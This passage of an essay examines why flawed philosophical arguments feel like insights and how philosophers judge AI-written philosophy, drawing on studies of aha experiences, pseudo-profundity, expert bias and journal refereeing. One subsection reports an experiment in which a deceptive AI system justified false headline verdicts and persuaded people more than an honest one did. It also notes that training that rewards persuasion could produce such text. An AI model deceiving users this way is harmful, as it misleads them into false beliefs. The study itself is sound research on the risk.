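The last step has its own problem. Before Moore wrote, Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, had pointed out that if each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it does not follow that anybody desires the whole. In a letter of 1868, Mill explained that he had meant only that if A's, B's and C's happiness are each a good, their sum must be a good. This more modest claim gives A no obvious reason to promote B's happiness, which utilitarians think A should do.

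### What exposed the errors, and how long it took

| Argument | Proposed flaw | What exposed it | Time from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anselm, 1078 | Disputed: begs the question, or treats existence as a feature, or shifts between readings | Parody, then analysis of "exists" | About 1 year to Gaunilo's parody, about 700 to Kant's diagnosis |
| Gödel's manuscript, 1970 | Contradictory axioms | Automated theorem prover | 43 years |
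| Berkeley, 1710 | Confuses the act of thinking with what one thinks about | Parallel cases and close attention to wording | No clear date |
| Mill, 1861 | One word in two senses | Close attention to wording | At most 42 years |

The times taken to find these flaws are less comparable than they look. Gaunilo needed about a year to show that something was wrong with Anselm's proof, but Descartes was defending a similar argument more than five centuries later. People can go on accepting an argument after an objection is published, particularly if the objection doesn't identify the flaw. Whether Gaunilo's island example alone entitled readers to reject the proof is a separate question. By contrast, hardly anyone suspected a contradiction in Gödel's argument, but once Leo-II had found it and people had checked it, the flaw was no longer open to dispute.

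I think the difference is mostly due to precision. Gödel wrote definitions exact enough for a computer to show that they were inconsistent. Anselm, Berkeley and Mill wrote in ordinary language, so a defender can always propose another reading that removes the alleged mistake. Sometimes the defender is right, and the critic attacked something the author never said. But the new reading often needs a new premise, which makes it a different argument from the one that convinced people.

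This also affects what counts as a known error. If a flaw is a fault that informed people acknowledge once someone points it out, Gödel's contradiction clearly qualifies, but Anselm's proof is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports fairly wide agreement, even among believers, that no known ontological argument gives non-believers good reason to change their minds. People don't agree on which fault is responsible, however, and most kinds of ontological argument still have a few defenders. A list of philosophy's "known fallacies" would therefore probably include some cases of missed recognition, where the argument holds up on its author's intended reading.

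### Errors that nobody has exposed

These four cases cannot show what share of accepted arguments are flawed. Four is too few, and they include only errors that someone found. Anselm, Gödel, Berkeley and Mill attracted generations of critics because they were famous or their conclusions were startling. A subtle mistake in an argument for something everyone already believed would have had far fewer hostile readers.

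The recorded waiting times are also too short on average, because they leave out errors that no one has exposed yet. Suppose half of all philosophical errors take 10 years to expose and the other half take 1,000, for an average of 505 years. A historian studying errors made in the nineteenth century will know only of those that took 10 years, and may conclude that philosophers catch their mistakes quickly. The slowest cases in the historical record are therefore a better guide than the typical ones to how long an error can last, though even they cannot exceed the time people have spent looking.

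Some failed arguments have also been useful. Anselm's led to Gaunilo's method of parody, which philosophers still use, and to Kant's work on what it means to say that something exists. The effort to check Leo-II's contradiction produced a more efficient way of automating the logic S5. Benzmüller's *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* reports in its abstract that computers have helped to explore new and simpler variants of Gödel's proof, which theologians and philosophers now need to examine. An evaluator in 1970 would have been right to recommend Gödel's manuscript for the new questions it would open up, but recommending it as a proof would have been a mistake that took 43 years to come to light.

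## Why can a wrong argument feel like an insight?

People usually judge whether they have understood something by how it feels. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen (2021) separates that feeling from understanding itself, which is a grasp of how a subject's parts connect. The feeling often comes with understanding, but people can also have it without understanding, and then a flawed argument will seem like a discovery.

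The following argument is flawed, though parts of it may ring true:

1. Many people look back on an old promise and feel that somebody else made it.
2. They are right, because ten years of experience turn anyone into a different person.
3. A promise binds only the person who made it.
4. So a ten-year-old promise no longer binds anybody.
5. A promise is a self's debt to its own absence.

In step 2, becoming a different person means changing in character and outlook, which nearly everybody does. Step 3 is plausible only if "the person who made it" means one human being rather than another, as when a woman says her brother made the promise and she did not. So the argument uses "person" in two senses, the fault Moore alleged in Mill. The same reasoning would let a bank keep any money a customer deposited ten years ago, because the depositor no longer exists.

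A defender could reply that a great change of character does end one person and begin another. That is a serious position on personal identity, but it needs its own arguments, and the familiar fact that people change is not one of them. Step 5 adds nothing to the reasoning, and its meaning is unclear. It is there because sentences like it often impress readers, as some of the experiments below show.

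### An "aha" from the wrong source

Psychologists use "aha" for the sudden pleasure and certainty that can accompany a new idea. Bertrand Russell's exclamation over his tobacco tin, when he decided that the ontological argument was sound, looks like an example. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, proposed that people use this feeling as a shortcut for judging whether an idea is true. If so, an "aha" caused by something unrelated to a claim should still make the claim more believable.

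Their experiment had 300 participants and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Each participant read statements containing a scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". According to Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, half of the 26 statements were false, and participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before the answer appeared. They solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an "aha" on 39% of trials.

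Participants rated statements containing an anagram as truer when they had solved the anagram, whether the statement was true or false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also felt an "aha". But solving an anagram is no evidence for the statement it appears in. Unscrambling "Indonesia", for example, doesn't show that Indonesia owns the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia.

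Two years later, much the same team tested claims closer to philosophy. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) used 15 claims that, unlike trivia answers, nobody can simply verify. One was "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. Participants rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The claims averaged 7.21 when participants reported an "aha" and 6.35 when they did not. In a replication with a second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. These effects, 0.23 and 0.25 standard deviations, are much smaller than the one for trivia.

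Each of the two samples began with 1,500 people, but only 443 and 434 remained in the groups that solved anagrams. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of them, or who never or always reported an "aha". Ease of reading cannot explain the result. A scrambled word makes a claim harder to read, yet a comparison group that read the claims unscrambled gave them lower ratings.

More worryingly, some participants may have reported an "aha" because they liked the claim, rather than the other way around, since they reported it only after rating the claim. But the most believable claims produced about as many "aha" reports as the least believable ones, which is evidence against this.

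In a second experiment, with 1,564 recruits, some participants solved the anagram and then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. For them, an "aha" made no significant difference (6.20 against 6.02). This suggests that the feeling has to arrive together with the claim. It doesn't show that a short pause protects a reader, because these participants had solved the anagram without the claim in front of them. In the promise argument, the feeling will always arrive with the claim, because the reader gets the "aha" from seeing how step 4 fits.

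Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, doubt that an "aha" report reveals much about how a person reached an idea. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually require people to abandon their first approach. The "aha" was strongest in students whose first move was correct. If it marked a sudden change of view, it should have been strongest in those who started wrongly and then recovered. Wiley and Miller think people use cues such as ease and pleasure to infer that they have had an insight, which would make the feeling easier to produce by accident.

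### How a reader comes to have a false insight

People report an "aha" even when somebody shows them the answer, so the anagram results may also apply to readers of an argument, who don't solve anything themselves. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, gave 160 Russian speakers picture-like word puzzles. An English equivalent is "KNOW LEDGE", which stands for a gap in knowledge. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it and again once they had found or read the answer. The further the difficulty rating fell, the stronger the "aha" tended to be.

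Moroshkina and colleagues explain the "aha" feeling as a response to unexpected ease. If the same is true of arguments, an author can strengthen the feeling by making a problem look hard before offering a simple solution. The promise argument does this on a small scale. Step 1 presents a slightly puzzling experience, and step 2 explains it in a few words.

A wrong solution can still produce the feeling of insight. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) showed 150 students lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", then had them solve anagrams. Some were lures, such as one that looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was really a scrambled "endanger". Students gave a wrong answer and reported an "aha" for it on 37% of trials with these lures, compared with 7% to 9% of trials with the other anagrams.

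A second experiment, with 150 people online, showed that the trick requires both a suggestive list and letters that resemble a related word. When the list suggested gardening and the letters resembled "gardener", false insights occurred on 24% of lure trials. The rate was 12% with the list alone, 7% with the resemblance alone, and 9% with neither, and these three rates did not differ reliably.

The promise argument has both ingredients. Step 2 introduces the idea of a different person, and step 3 is worded similarly enough that the reader connects the two. The connection feels right because the reader has had that idea in mind for the past two sentences. This explanation is an analogy, since Grimmer and colleagues tested only anagrams.

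False insights feel only slightly less intense than true ones, so the feeling would give a careful reader little help in telling them apart. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants in the first experiment rated the intensity of their false insights at 5.81 on average and their correct ones at 6.12. In the second experiment, the averages were 5.43 and 6.06.

### Where the feeling is a good guide

The feeling still has some value. In many experiments, answers that come with an "aha" are more often correct than answers that don't. But nearly all of those experiments used puzzles with a single right answer. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, compared such puzzles with an open-ended task, using the same 100 people for both.

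In the puzzles, participants had to find a word that goes with three others ("cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). In the open-ended task, they invented uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two independent judges rated how creative the uses were. The average correlation between the strength of a person's "aha" and the quality of the answer was 0.59 for the puzzles but only 0.16 for the invented uses. Participants' ratings of their own uses rose much more steeply with the "aha" than the judges' ratings did.

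The same paper reanalyses diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their best idea each day for two weeks. Six months later, the writers had lowered their ratings of their "aha" ideas from 5.07 to 4.59 out of 7 but raised their ratings of their other ideas. The physicists had raised their ratings of their "aha" ideas from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues treat problems in physics as mostly having one answer, unlike problems in writing, though they admit that the two professions differ in many other ways.

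Philosophy seems to fall in between. Whether step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 has a right answer, much like a puzzle, and a trained reader's feeling about it may be quite reliable. But nobody can check whether a premise about personal identity is credible, or whether an idea is important. Readers can't tell from the feeling of insight alone which of these questions it answers, so they may take satisfaction with a neat step as evidence for a doubtful premise. An idea can also be creative without being true, and nobody has run the comparison on philosophical arguments.

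### Why obscure sentences seem deep

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues studied sentences with correct grammar but no intended meaning. Websites had generated them by combining vague buzzwords at random, as in "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27% of the students averaged above 3.

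The third study, with 114 Americans recruited online, added real tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra to the vague sentences and compared them with other kinds of sentence. Participants rated the vague sentences (2.72 on average) almost as highly as popular motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" (3.05), and far above plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" (1.44).

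Pennycook and colleagues consider two explanations. Some people may be generous towards everything they read, and some may be poor at noticing when a sentence lacks meaning. A stricter standard would correct an evaluator's generosity, though the evaluator would also reject more good arguments. It would not make an evaluator better at noticing when a sentence lacks meaning.

They found some evidence for both. In the third study, people who did better on a test of common reasoning errors rated the vague sentences lower but did not reliably rate the quotations lower, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. The fourth study gave weaker support for this, because good reasoners rated both kinds of sentence lower and were clearly better at telling them apart only among participants who did not report knowing who Chopra was.

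The instructions may also have raised the ratings. Participants read that the statements came from "relevant websites" and that they should think about what each might mean. It is sensible to assume that a sentence's author meant something and to work out what that might be. Participants could also rate a sentence as fairly profound without believing it, and it isn't clear what believing that "wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" would involve.

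In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber explains why readers might be especially generous to a famous author. He observes that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", and he traces this to trust, authority and the way people interpret one another. When a trusted author writes something incomprehensible, a reader can conclude either that the text is defective or that it is too deep for them, and trust makes the second conclusion more likely. In a passage that mon0 quotes in the blog post *Runaway Authority*, Sperber says he learned how obscurity inspires awe by living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida.

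Sperber adds that the effect can reinforce itself as it spreads through a population. Suppose ten students each find a book baffling, and each hears that the other nine admire it. Each now seems to have nine people's word that the book is deep, although none of the ten has understood it. They then recommend it to new readers, who hear praise from even more people. This is another case of overlapping errors making a second opinion worth little. Sperber offers this as an explanation, not an experimental result, and some difficult books are worth the effort.

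Step 5 of the promise argument relies on this kind of generosity. A reader who cannot restate "a self's debt to its own absence" in plain words may blame themselves. Because the sentence comes last, its apparent depth may also improve the reader's opinion of the four steps before it.

### Why clear arguments end inquiry too early

Nguyen's main claim is that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people treat confusion as a sign to keep going and clarity as a sign that they have probably done enough. This is reasonable, but an argument that feels clear early enough can escape inspection. Nguyen compares such an argument to a Potemkin village, where facades are enough if they persuade visitors not to go inside.

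A wrong argument can feel like an insight partly because of fluency, which is how easily a person takes something in. Nguyen cites studies in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or in a more legible typeface. He also reports Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach's calculation that fluency is a good guide to truth when a person meets more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true ones rises. If flawed philosophical arguments become more common and are just as fluent as sound ones, trusting fluency will mislead readers more often than it used to.

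Nguyen thinks a fuller imitation of understanding could persuade people to stop investigating a question they cared about, even if fluency alone might not. First, scattered facts seem to fit together. Then people feel a sense of power because the new idea lets them explain one thing after another. His examples include conspiracy theories, and he quotes a flat-Earth believer who said the universe now felt "more manageable".

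The promise argument can produce both parts. Readers accept step 2 easily because "I'm not the person I was" is a cliché. Once step 4 seems to follow, they can apply it to wedding vows, old feuds and school reunions, and each application feels like further confirmation. But these applications don't test the argument, because they all use the same double meaning. The bank deposit example does, but a reader who already feels the question is settled has no reason to look for such a case.

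Nguyen notes that false clarity has quick consequences in some fields. If engineers have a neat but mistaken theory of bridges, their bridges fall down. Mistaken theories of morality and value produce no such obvious failures, so people who hold them get little warning that their sense of clarity has misled them. Nguyen presents his central claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. The fluency studies support part of it, but they measured what people believed, not when they stopped inquiring.

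Readers sometimes admire what confuses them, as Sperber describes, and sometimes investigate it, as Nguyen describes, probably depending on whom they blame for the confusion. A reader who blames the author will look for the fault, while one who blames themselves may defer to the author. Readers of an obscure text leave the crucial step unchecked because they cannot tell what it claims, and readers of a falsely clear text do so because they feel they have already checked it.

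An argument can also combine obscurity and clarity, as Franklin thought Putnam's did. A reader who has struggled through difficult technical material may be relieved to reach a simple inference, even a bad one. But a critic can find the flaw in a clear argument, whereas an obscure author can always say that the critic has misunderstood.

### Explanations from a deceptive AI

An AI system can supply reasons for a false statement as easily as for a true one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment on how such reasons affect people's beliefs. The 1,192 participants judged news headlines with help from an AI system, giving 20 observations each and 23,840 in total. The system was either honest or deceptive, and it labelled headlines true or false either with or without an explanation.

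Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive labels alone, so the reasons themselves had an effect. They also persuaded people more than honest explanations did. One possible cause is the advantage Nguyen attributes to manipulators, who can choose whatever sounds best because they do not have to be accurate. Another is that honest explanations had less opportunity to change people's beliefs, because someone who already doubts a false headline cannot doubt it much more when an honest system agrees.

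Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations were less credible when they were logically invalid, which suggests that readers respond to reasoning as well as to tone. But this protects readers only if they notice that the reason doesn't support the verdict. It is easy to see that a newspaper's typeface does not make its headline false. The flaw in the promise argument is much harder to see, because the argument is valid if "person" keeps one meaning throughout, and its premises are plausible if the meaning shifts. Lewis described the same problem in ontological arguments.

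The deception in this experiment was deliberate, but a model could produce the same text if it were sincerely mistaken or if its training had rewarded it for persuading people.

### From slogans and headlines to philosophy

All the experiments described here used short material. The "aha" studies used trivia, word puzzles and one-sentence claims about life; Pennycook and colleagues used slogans; and Danry and colleagues used news headlines. None asked anybody to evaluate an extended philosophical argument. Sperber and Nguyen discuss extended thought, but they argue from examples and other people's research.

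Philosophy referees should be harder to mislead than participants in the anagram experiments, because they have days instead of seconds, expect to find mistakes and can test each premise separately. Writing a summary will also often expose a sentence that has no clear meaning. But other differences could make philosophy riskier. The anagrams had nothing to do with the truth of the claims, and Laukkonen and colleagues ask how much stronger the effect of a relevant "aha" might be. A long argument can also produce the feeling several times, and it has more steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

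A rough calculation shows that even a small effect could lead an evaluator to credit more flawed arguments. Suppose the lenient evaluator described earlier credits arguments that score above a fixed threshold, and the scores of good and flawed arguments each follow a bell curve. If a feeling of insight raises every score by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect for one-sentence worldviews, the hit rate rises from 80% to 86% and the false-positive rate from 20% to 28%. If 5% of the arguments are good, the share of credited arguments that are good falls from 17% to 14%.

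That loss is modest, but it assumes that the feeling helps good arguments as much as flawed ones. If it helps only the flawed ones, the share falls to 13%. A stricter evaluator credits fewer flawed arguments, but the feeling increases that number by a larger proportion, because so few flawed arguments normally reach a high threshold that even a small shift adds a large fraction. For an evaluator with a false-positive rate of 2%, the same shift raises the rate to about 3.6%.

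## How well do people judge philosophy written by AI?

Professional philosophers spend years looking for faults in arguments, so they should be harder to fool than the students and online volunteers in most experiments on insight and profundity, though how much harder is less clear. Well before chatbots could write passable philosophy, researchers found that the order and wording of familiar moral cases affect philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

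### How steady expert judgment is without AI

The best-known experiments use two stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but disapprove of pushing the man.

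In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios. Their participants were 324 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, 753 with a graduate degree in something else and 1,389 with neither. People who had just read about pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley judged diverting the trolley with a switch more harshly. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other two groups.

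The order of the stories also changed which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Their views on the doctrine of double effect depended substantially on which story had come first, though a philosopher's view of it ought to rest on years of reading. The doctrine holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), also tested the effect of wording. If a disease threatens 600 people, a plan that "saves 200" is the same as a plan under which "400 die", but people are more willing to gamble on an alternative when they read about deaths. The wording swayed philosophers no less than other academics. Asking some participants to pause and consider other versions or descriptions of the case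 made no difference. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue.

Defenders of philosophical expertise have two main replies. One is that the cases are too famous, as Regina Rini argued in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015). A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for a decade already has verdicts and commitments about it, while a newcomer is thinking it through for the first time, so the two groups are not doing the same task. This is a fair objection to comparing them, but it doesn't explain why philosophers with settled opinions still gave different answers depending on the order of the cases.

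The other reply is that philosophers' skill lies in something other than their gut reactions to cases. Anna Drożdżowicz's *Philosophical Expertise Beyond Intuitions* (2018) suggests looking for it in abilities such as analysing arguments. On this view, a philosopher could be as easily swayed as anyone else about trolley cases and still be excellent at noticing that a conclusion does not follow. There is also some evidence that philosophers have a modest advantage with cases. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases did slightly better than the laypeople.

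The second reply seems right, and it matters for false recognition, since finding a bad inference is a different task from reacting to a story. But many arguments in ethics use a judgment about a case as a premise. An essay can describe the footbridge first, so that readers judge the switch more harshly, and then build on that judgment in steps that might contain no errors. Someone working with a chatbot can also try the cases in every order and keep the most persuasive version.

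### Telling AI text from human text

Researchers have mostly asked readers of AI-written philosophy to judge who wrote a text or how good it seems. These judgments don't directly measure false recognition. To measure it, researchers need to give readers an argument with a known flaw and see whether they credit it.

A reader can have one of these abilities and lack another. One person reading the argument about old promises might guess correctly that a chatbot wrote it, prefer it to a clumsy student essay on the same subject, and never notice that "person" changes its meaning halfway through. Another might dislike the prose and think a human wrote it, but spot the double meaning at once. The first reader would do better in a study of AI detection, but only the second has avoided false recognition.

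*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the best-known study of whether readers can detect philosophy written by AI, is now dated. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

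The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%. Another 98 people, recruited online, answered only five of the questions and scored 24%, barely above chance.

The blog post *smart software can output like a real humanoid philosopher* (2022) quotes Schwitzgebel as saying that even experts had "substantial difficulty" with the task. The experts still succeeded two and a half times as often as they would have by guessing, so the post goes too far in concluding that people cannot tell the difference. A wrong choice also showed only that a reader thought Dennett would have given the model's answer, not that the reader had accepted a bad argument, since that answer might have been reasonable.

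More recent systems write much better than GPT-3, but on some material readers can still tell AI writing from human writing at a rate better than chance. *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, describes experiments in which participants read short justifications of moral and non-moral choices and said whether a person or a language model had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

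A guess about authorship can still help an evaluator a little. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI wrote half of a journal's submissions and that 5% of those hold up, compared with 30% of the human half. An editor who has no idea who wrote a paper should give it a 17.5% chance of holding up. If the editor can tell AI from human writing 75% of the time, a paper that looks AI-written has an 11% chance and one that looks human-written has a 24% chance. The editor could use that difference to decide what to read first, and Schwitzgebel's case for discounting AI-written philosophy depends on a difference of this kind. But the editor would still have to read the papers to find out which ones hold up.

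### Preferring what AI wrote

When readers don't know who wrote moral advice, they often like an AI's at least as much as an expert's. Danica Dillion and colleagues tested this in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), using 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. In their main comparison, 900 Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

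In the last of those ratings, participants judged GPT-4o's advice to be more correct, but nobody had an independent way to check whether it was. GPT-4o may have given better advice, more agreeable advice, or the same advice with more reassuring explanations, and the ratings would look the same in each case. The paper's title refers only to "perceived" expertise.

Experts can also prefer AI answers in their own subject. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 representative questions for courses on contracts. Without knowing who wrote each answer, they rated the AI's answers above those of other law professors. This is stronger evidence of quality than the general public's approval, because a contracts professor can check much of an answer against statutes and cases, but philosophers have far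 less to check an answer against.

The preference isn't universal, either. In the DeepMind experiments, participants overall agreed no more with one source than with the other. Preferences are also relative, so if two answers to a question both rest on a false premise, one of them will still get the higher rating.

In the study closest to the present question, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymised answers to philosophical questions, some by people and some by an AI system. In the interviews, the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally doubted on principle that it could think philosophically at all. As they increasingly recognised its formal skill, they became stricter about what they counted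 as philosophy.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the version of the study in a 2026 workshop volume, which reports that participants' blind ratings credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. In interviews, the same participants denied that AI had any philosophical standing. Weinberg suggests that they may have been changing their standards to protect themselves. Meng and colleagues give a kinder explanation, that the study prompted participants to think harder about what makes philosophy human, such as lived experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts.

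Some participants may also have mistaken an old idea for a new one because the AI had restated a point from an article they had never seen. A high originality rating could reflect either this mistake or a correct judgment that the idea is new, and in both cases the idea could still be false.

The two versions of the paper also differ on originality. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Meng and colleagues report that participants found the AI good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but consistently weak in dialectical reasoning, originality and "embodied understanding". In the 2026 version, participants attributed originality to the AI when they didn't know who had written the answers. Both could be true if, for example, the AI's answers scored lower than the human ones on average but still got some credit for originality. But with only 16 participants, a few changed ratings could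 make a large difference, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

### Detecting a flaw

A direct test would mix arguments with known flaws among arguments that hold up, and count how many of the flawed ones readers credited. None of the studies of Dennett's imitator, "The Ethicist" and the 16 philosophers used arguments with known flaws. Such evidence about AI-written philosophy is very scarce, and the false-positive rates of 20% and 2% used in the earlier calculations are still guesses.

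The critiques that Cooper and colleagues rated by hand are probably the closest material to what such a test would need. They include some that are persuasive but flawed, such as one claiming that a report of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs already contains an "ought". But the human ratings serve as the standard of correctness, so they can't also show how often humans are wrong. To measure that, someone would have to give the critiques to new readers who had not seen the scores.

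One difficulty is choosing the flaws. Philosophers know Moore's objection to Mill, so an experiment that used Mill's argument would mostly test their memory. A new argument with a crude mistake would make every evaluator look accurate. The flawed arguments need to be new and about as persuasive as those that evaluators meet in practice, and someone has to confirm that the supposedly good arguments are actually good. The error rate then applies only to flaws of roughly that difficulty. A referee who catches 95% of the simple equivocations in a test might catch far fewer contradictions like the one in Gödel's axioms.

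The experiment with deceptive explanations of news headlines did have known correct answers. Philosophers judging arguments in their own field should do better than its participants, but neither that experiment nor a preference for one advice columnist over another can show how much better.

### What editors and referees see

Evidence from real journals is much less tidy. Noichl's estimate that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 might be AI-generated is the most systematic figure available, but it measures AI use, not anyone's errors. His detector looks for text that an AI model has written or processed in any form, so it could flag a paper whose author worked out the argument alone and then had a chatbot polish or translate it. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), which republished his analysis, describes the 12% more cautiously as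 work that involves "some AI assistance" and notes that the figure varies with the choice of detector and threshold.

Noichl drew his sample of published work from two well-regarded journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large archives where philosophers deposit their papers. The journals supplied only 568 papers from 2021 onwards, so most of the sample must come from the archives, and the 12% is not a figure for leading journals either.

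In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who edits for a journal, writes that he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being largely AI-written. He thinks a worthwhile paper of that kind is possible, but only one of the dozen seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He suspected another only after the referee's comments came back. Authors typically set up a formal apparatus and never used it, or promised to argue for an idea and then gave no argument.

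Daniel Greco, another philosopher who has handled such papers as both editor and referee, reports in the same discussion that he has never suspected AI in a paper he thought was good. The papers he suspects go on for pages while saying very little, or have other serious problems. Graham Harman mentions refereeing an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially comma-separated lists of terms.

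These reports suggest that experienced readers easily reject the bad AI papers they notice. But readers often suspect AI because the writing is bad. If a chatbot produced a smooth paper with one well-hidden mistake, Greco might accept it, or reject it for an unrelated reason, without adding it to his list of AI papers. For the same reason, Easwaran's one in twelve is a poor guide to how much AI-written philosophy is promising enough for a referee, and a paper can be that promising even if its argument fails.

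Easwaran added that if a paper looks like a real paper throughout, makes a point and gives some sort of argument for it, a human is almost certainly thinking about the project. That may well have been true of the submissions he had seen. Another commenter, Jade Schiff, replied that this inference would become less certain as AI improves. An editor who relies on it will be least suspicious of the AI-written papers that best imitate an argument.

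Suspecting that AI wrote a paper also causes errors. In the case that started the discussion, an associate professor became convinced, after about 20 minutes with a submission, that AI had written most or all of it. The editor was not convinced, and the professor rejected the paper with brief comments. The professor may have been right about both the authorship and the quality. But a referee who has already decided that a paper is not worth anyone's time is unlikely to look hard for a good argument in it. Rejecting a good paper on this basis avoids the risk of crediting a flawed argument, but it means a good one goes unrecognized. The advice at the top of the post is to stop refereeing once the suspicion arises, because it may distort the assessment.

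The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knew that an article they published in August 2026 was largely the work of an AI, and they wanted to start a debate. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence about whether readers can catch hidden flaws. The journal's later ban also doesn't show that the argument failed.

A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* takes a more welcoming view in *Strokovna revija*, a column in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The journal now receives papers written mostly or entirely by AI and has begun to use the commercial detector Pangram. But the co-editor asks why it should reject an article that the best human and AI reviewers agree meets its standards. Accepting such articles is reasonable if the reviewers seldom credit flawed arguments and don't all make the same mistakes, but nobody has established either condition for philosophy.

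Philosophers still lack a clear success by AI to compare these papers with. Strohmaier wrote in *AI for Philosophy* (October 2026) that there were no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems. Two weeks earlier, Daily Nous had reported on a new study of AI's philosophical skills, which he cites as a sign of growing interest in the subject. Strohmaier, who works in both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, is optimistic and expects AI to do well in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a system can formalize published theories and search for counterexamples in bulk.

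By then AI had already settled long-standing conjectures in mathematics, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the shortage of philosophical successes. Strohmaier observes that AI systems tend to dwell on minor technical points and that nobody has specialised them for philosophical innovation. Some AI-written argument may also have solved a problem without readers recognising it. Philosophers mostly can't run a program to check a disputed argument, as mathematicians can with a proof.

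### A competition for AI philosophy

The AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, should provide better examples. Entrants could each submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Easwaran and Greco. The organisers plan to announce results at the end of January 2027.

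The winners will give some idea of how good AI-assisted philosophy can be when people try hard to make it good, whereas journal editors mostly see work from people who hoped to save effort. But the competition doesn't test the judges, because nobody knows in advance which essays are flawed, and the judges know that AI wrote all of them. The essay that wins first prize will have impressed the panel more than its rivals did, but all of the essays could still be flawed.

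Still, winning a large competition can be much better evidence that an essay holds up than a single referee's approval. Suppose 15 of 300 essays hold up, the panel is no more accurate than the lenient evaluator described earlier, and the scores for good essays and for flawed essays each follow a bell curve. Only 17% of the essays this evaluator credits would hold up. But the highest-scoring essay would be one of the 15 good ones about 80% of the time, because a flawed essay rarely scores as high as the best good essay.

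That calculation assumes that the flawed essays weren't selected for seeming impressive. But an entrant can generate 50 essays, ask other AI systems which is most impressive and submit that one. If many entrants do this, more of the flawed essays will score very highly, and the 80% will fall. The reports on methods could help by showing how many drafts an entrant discarded, which readers of an argument usually don't know.

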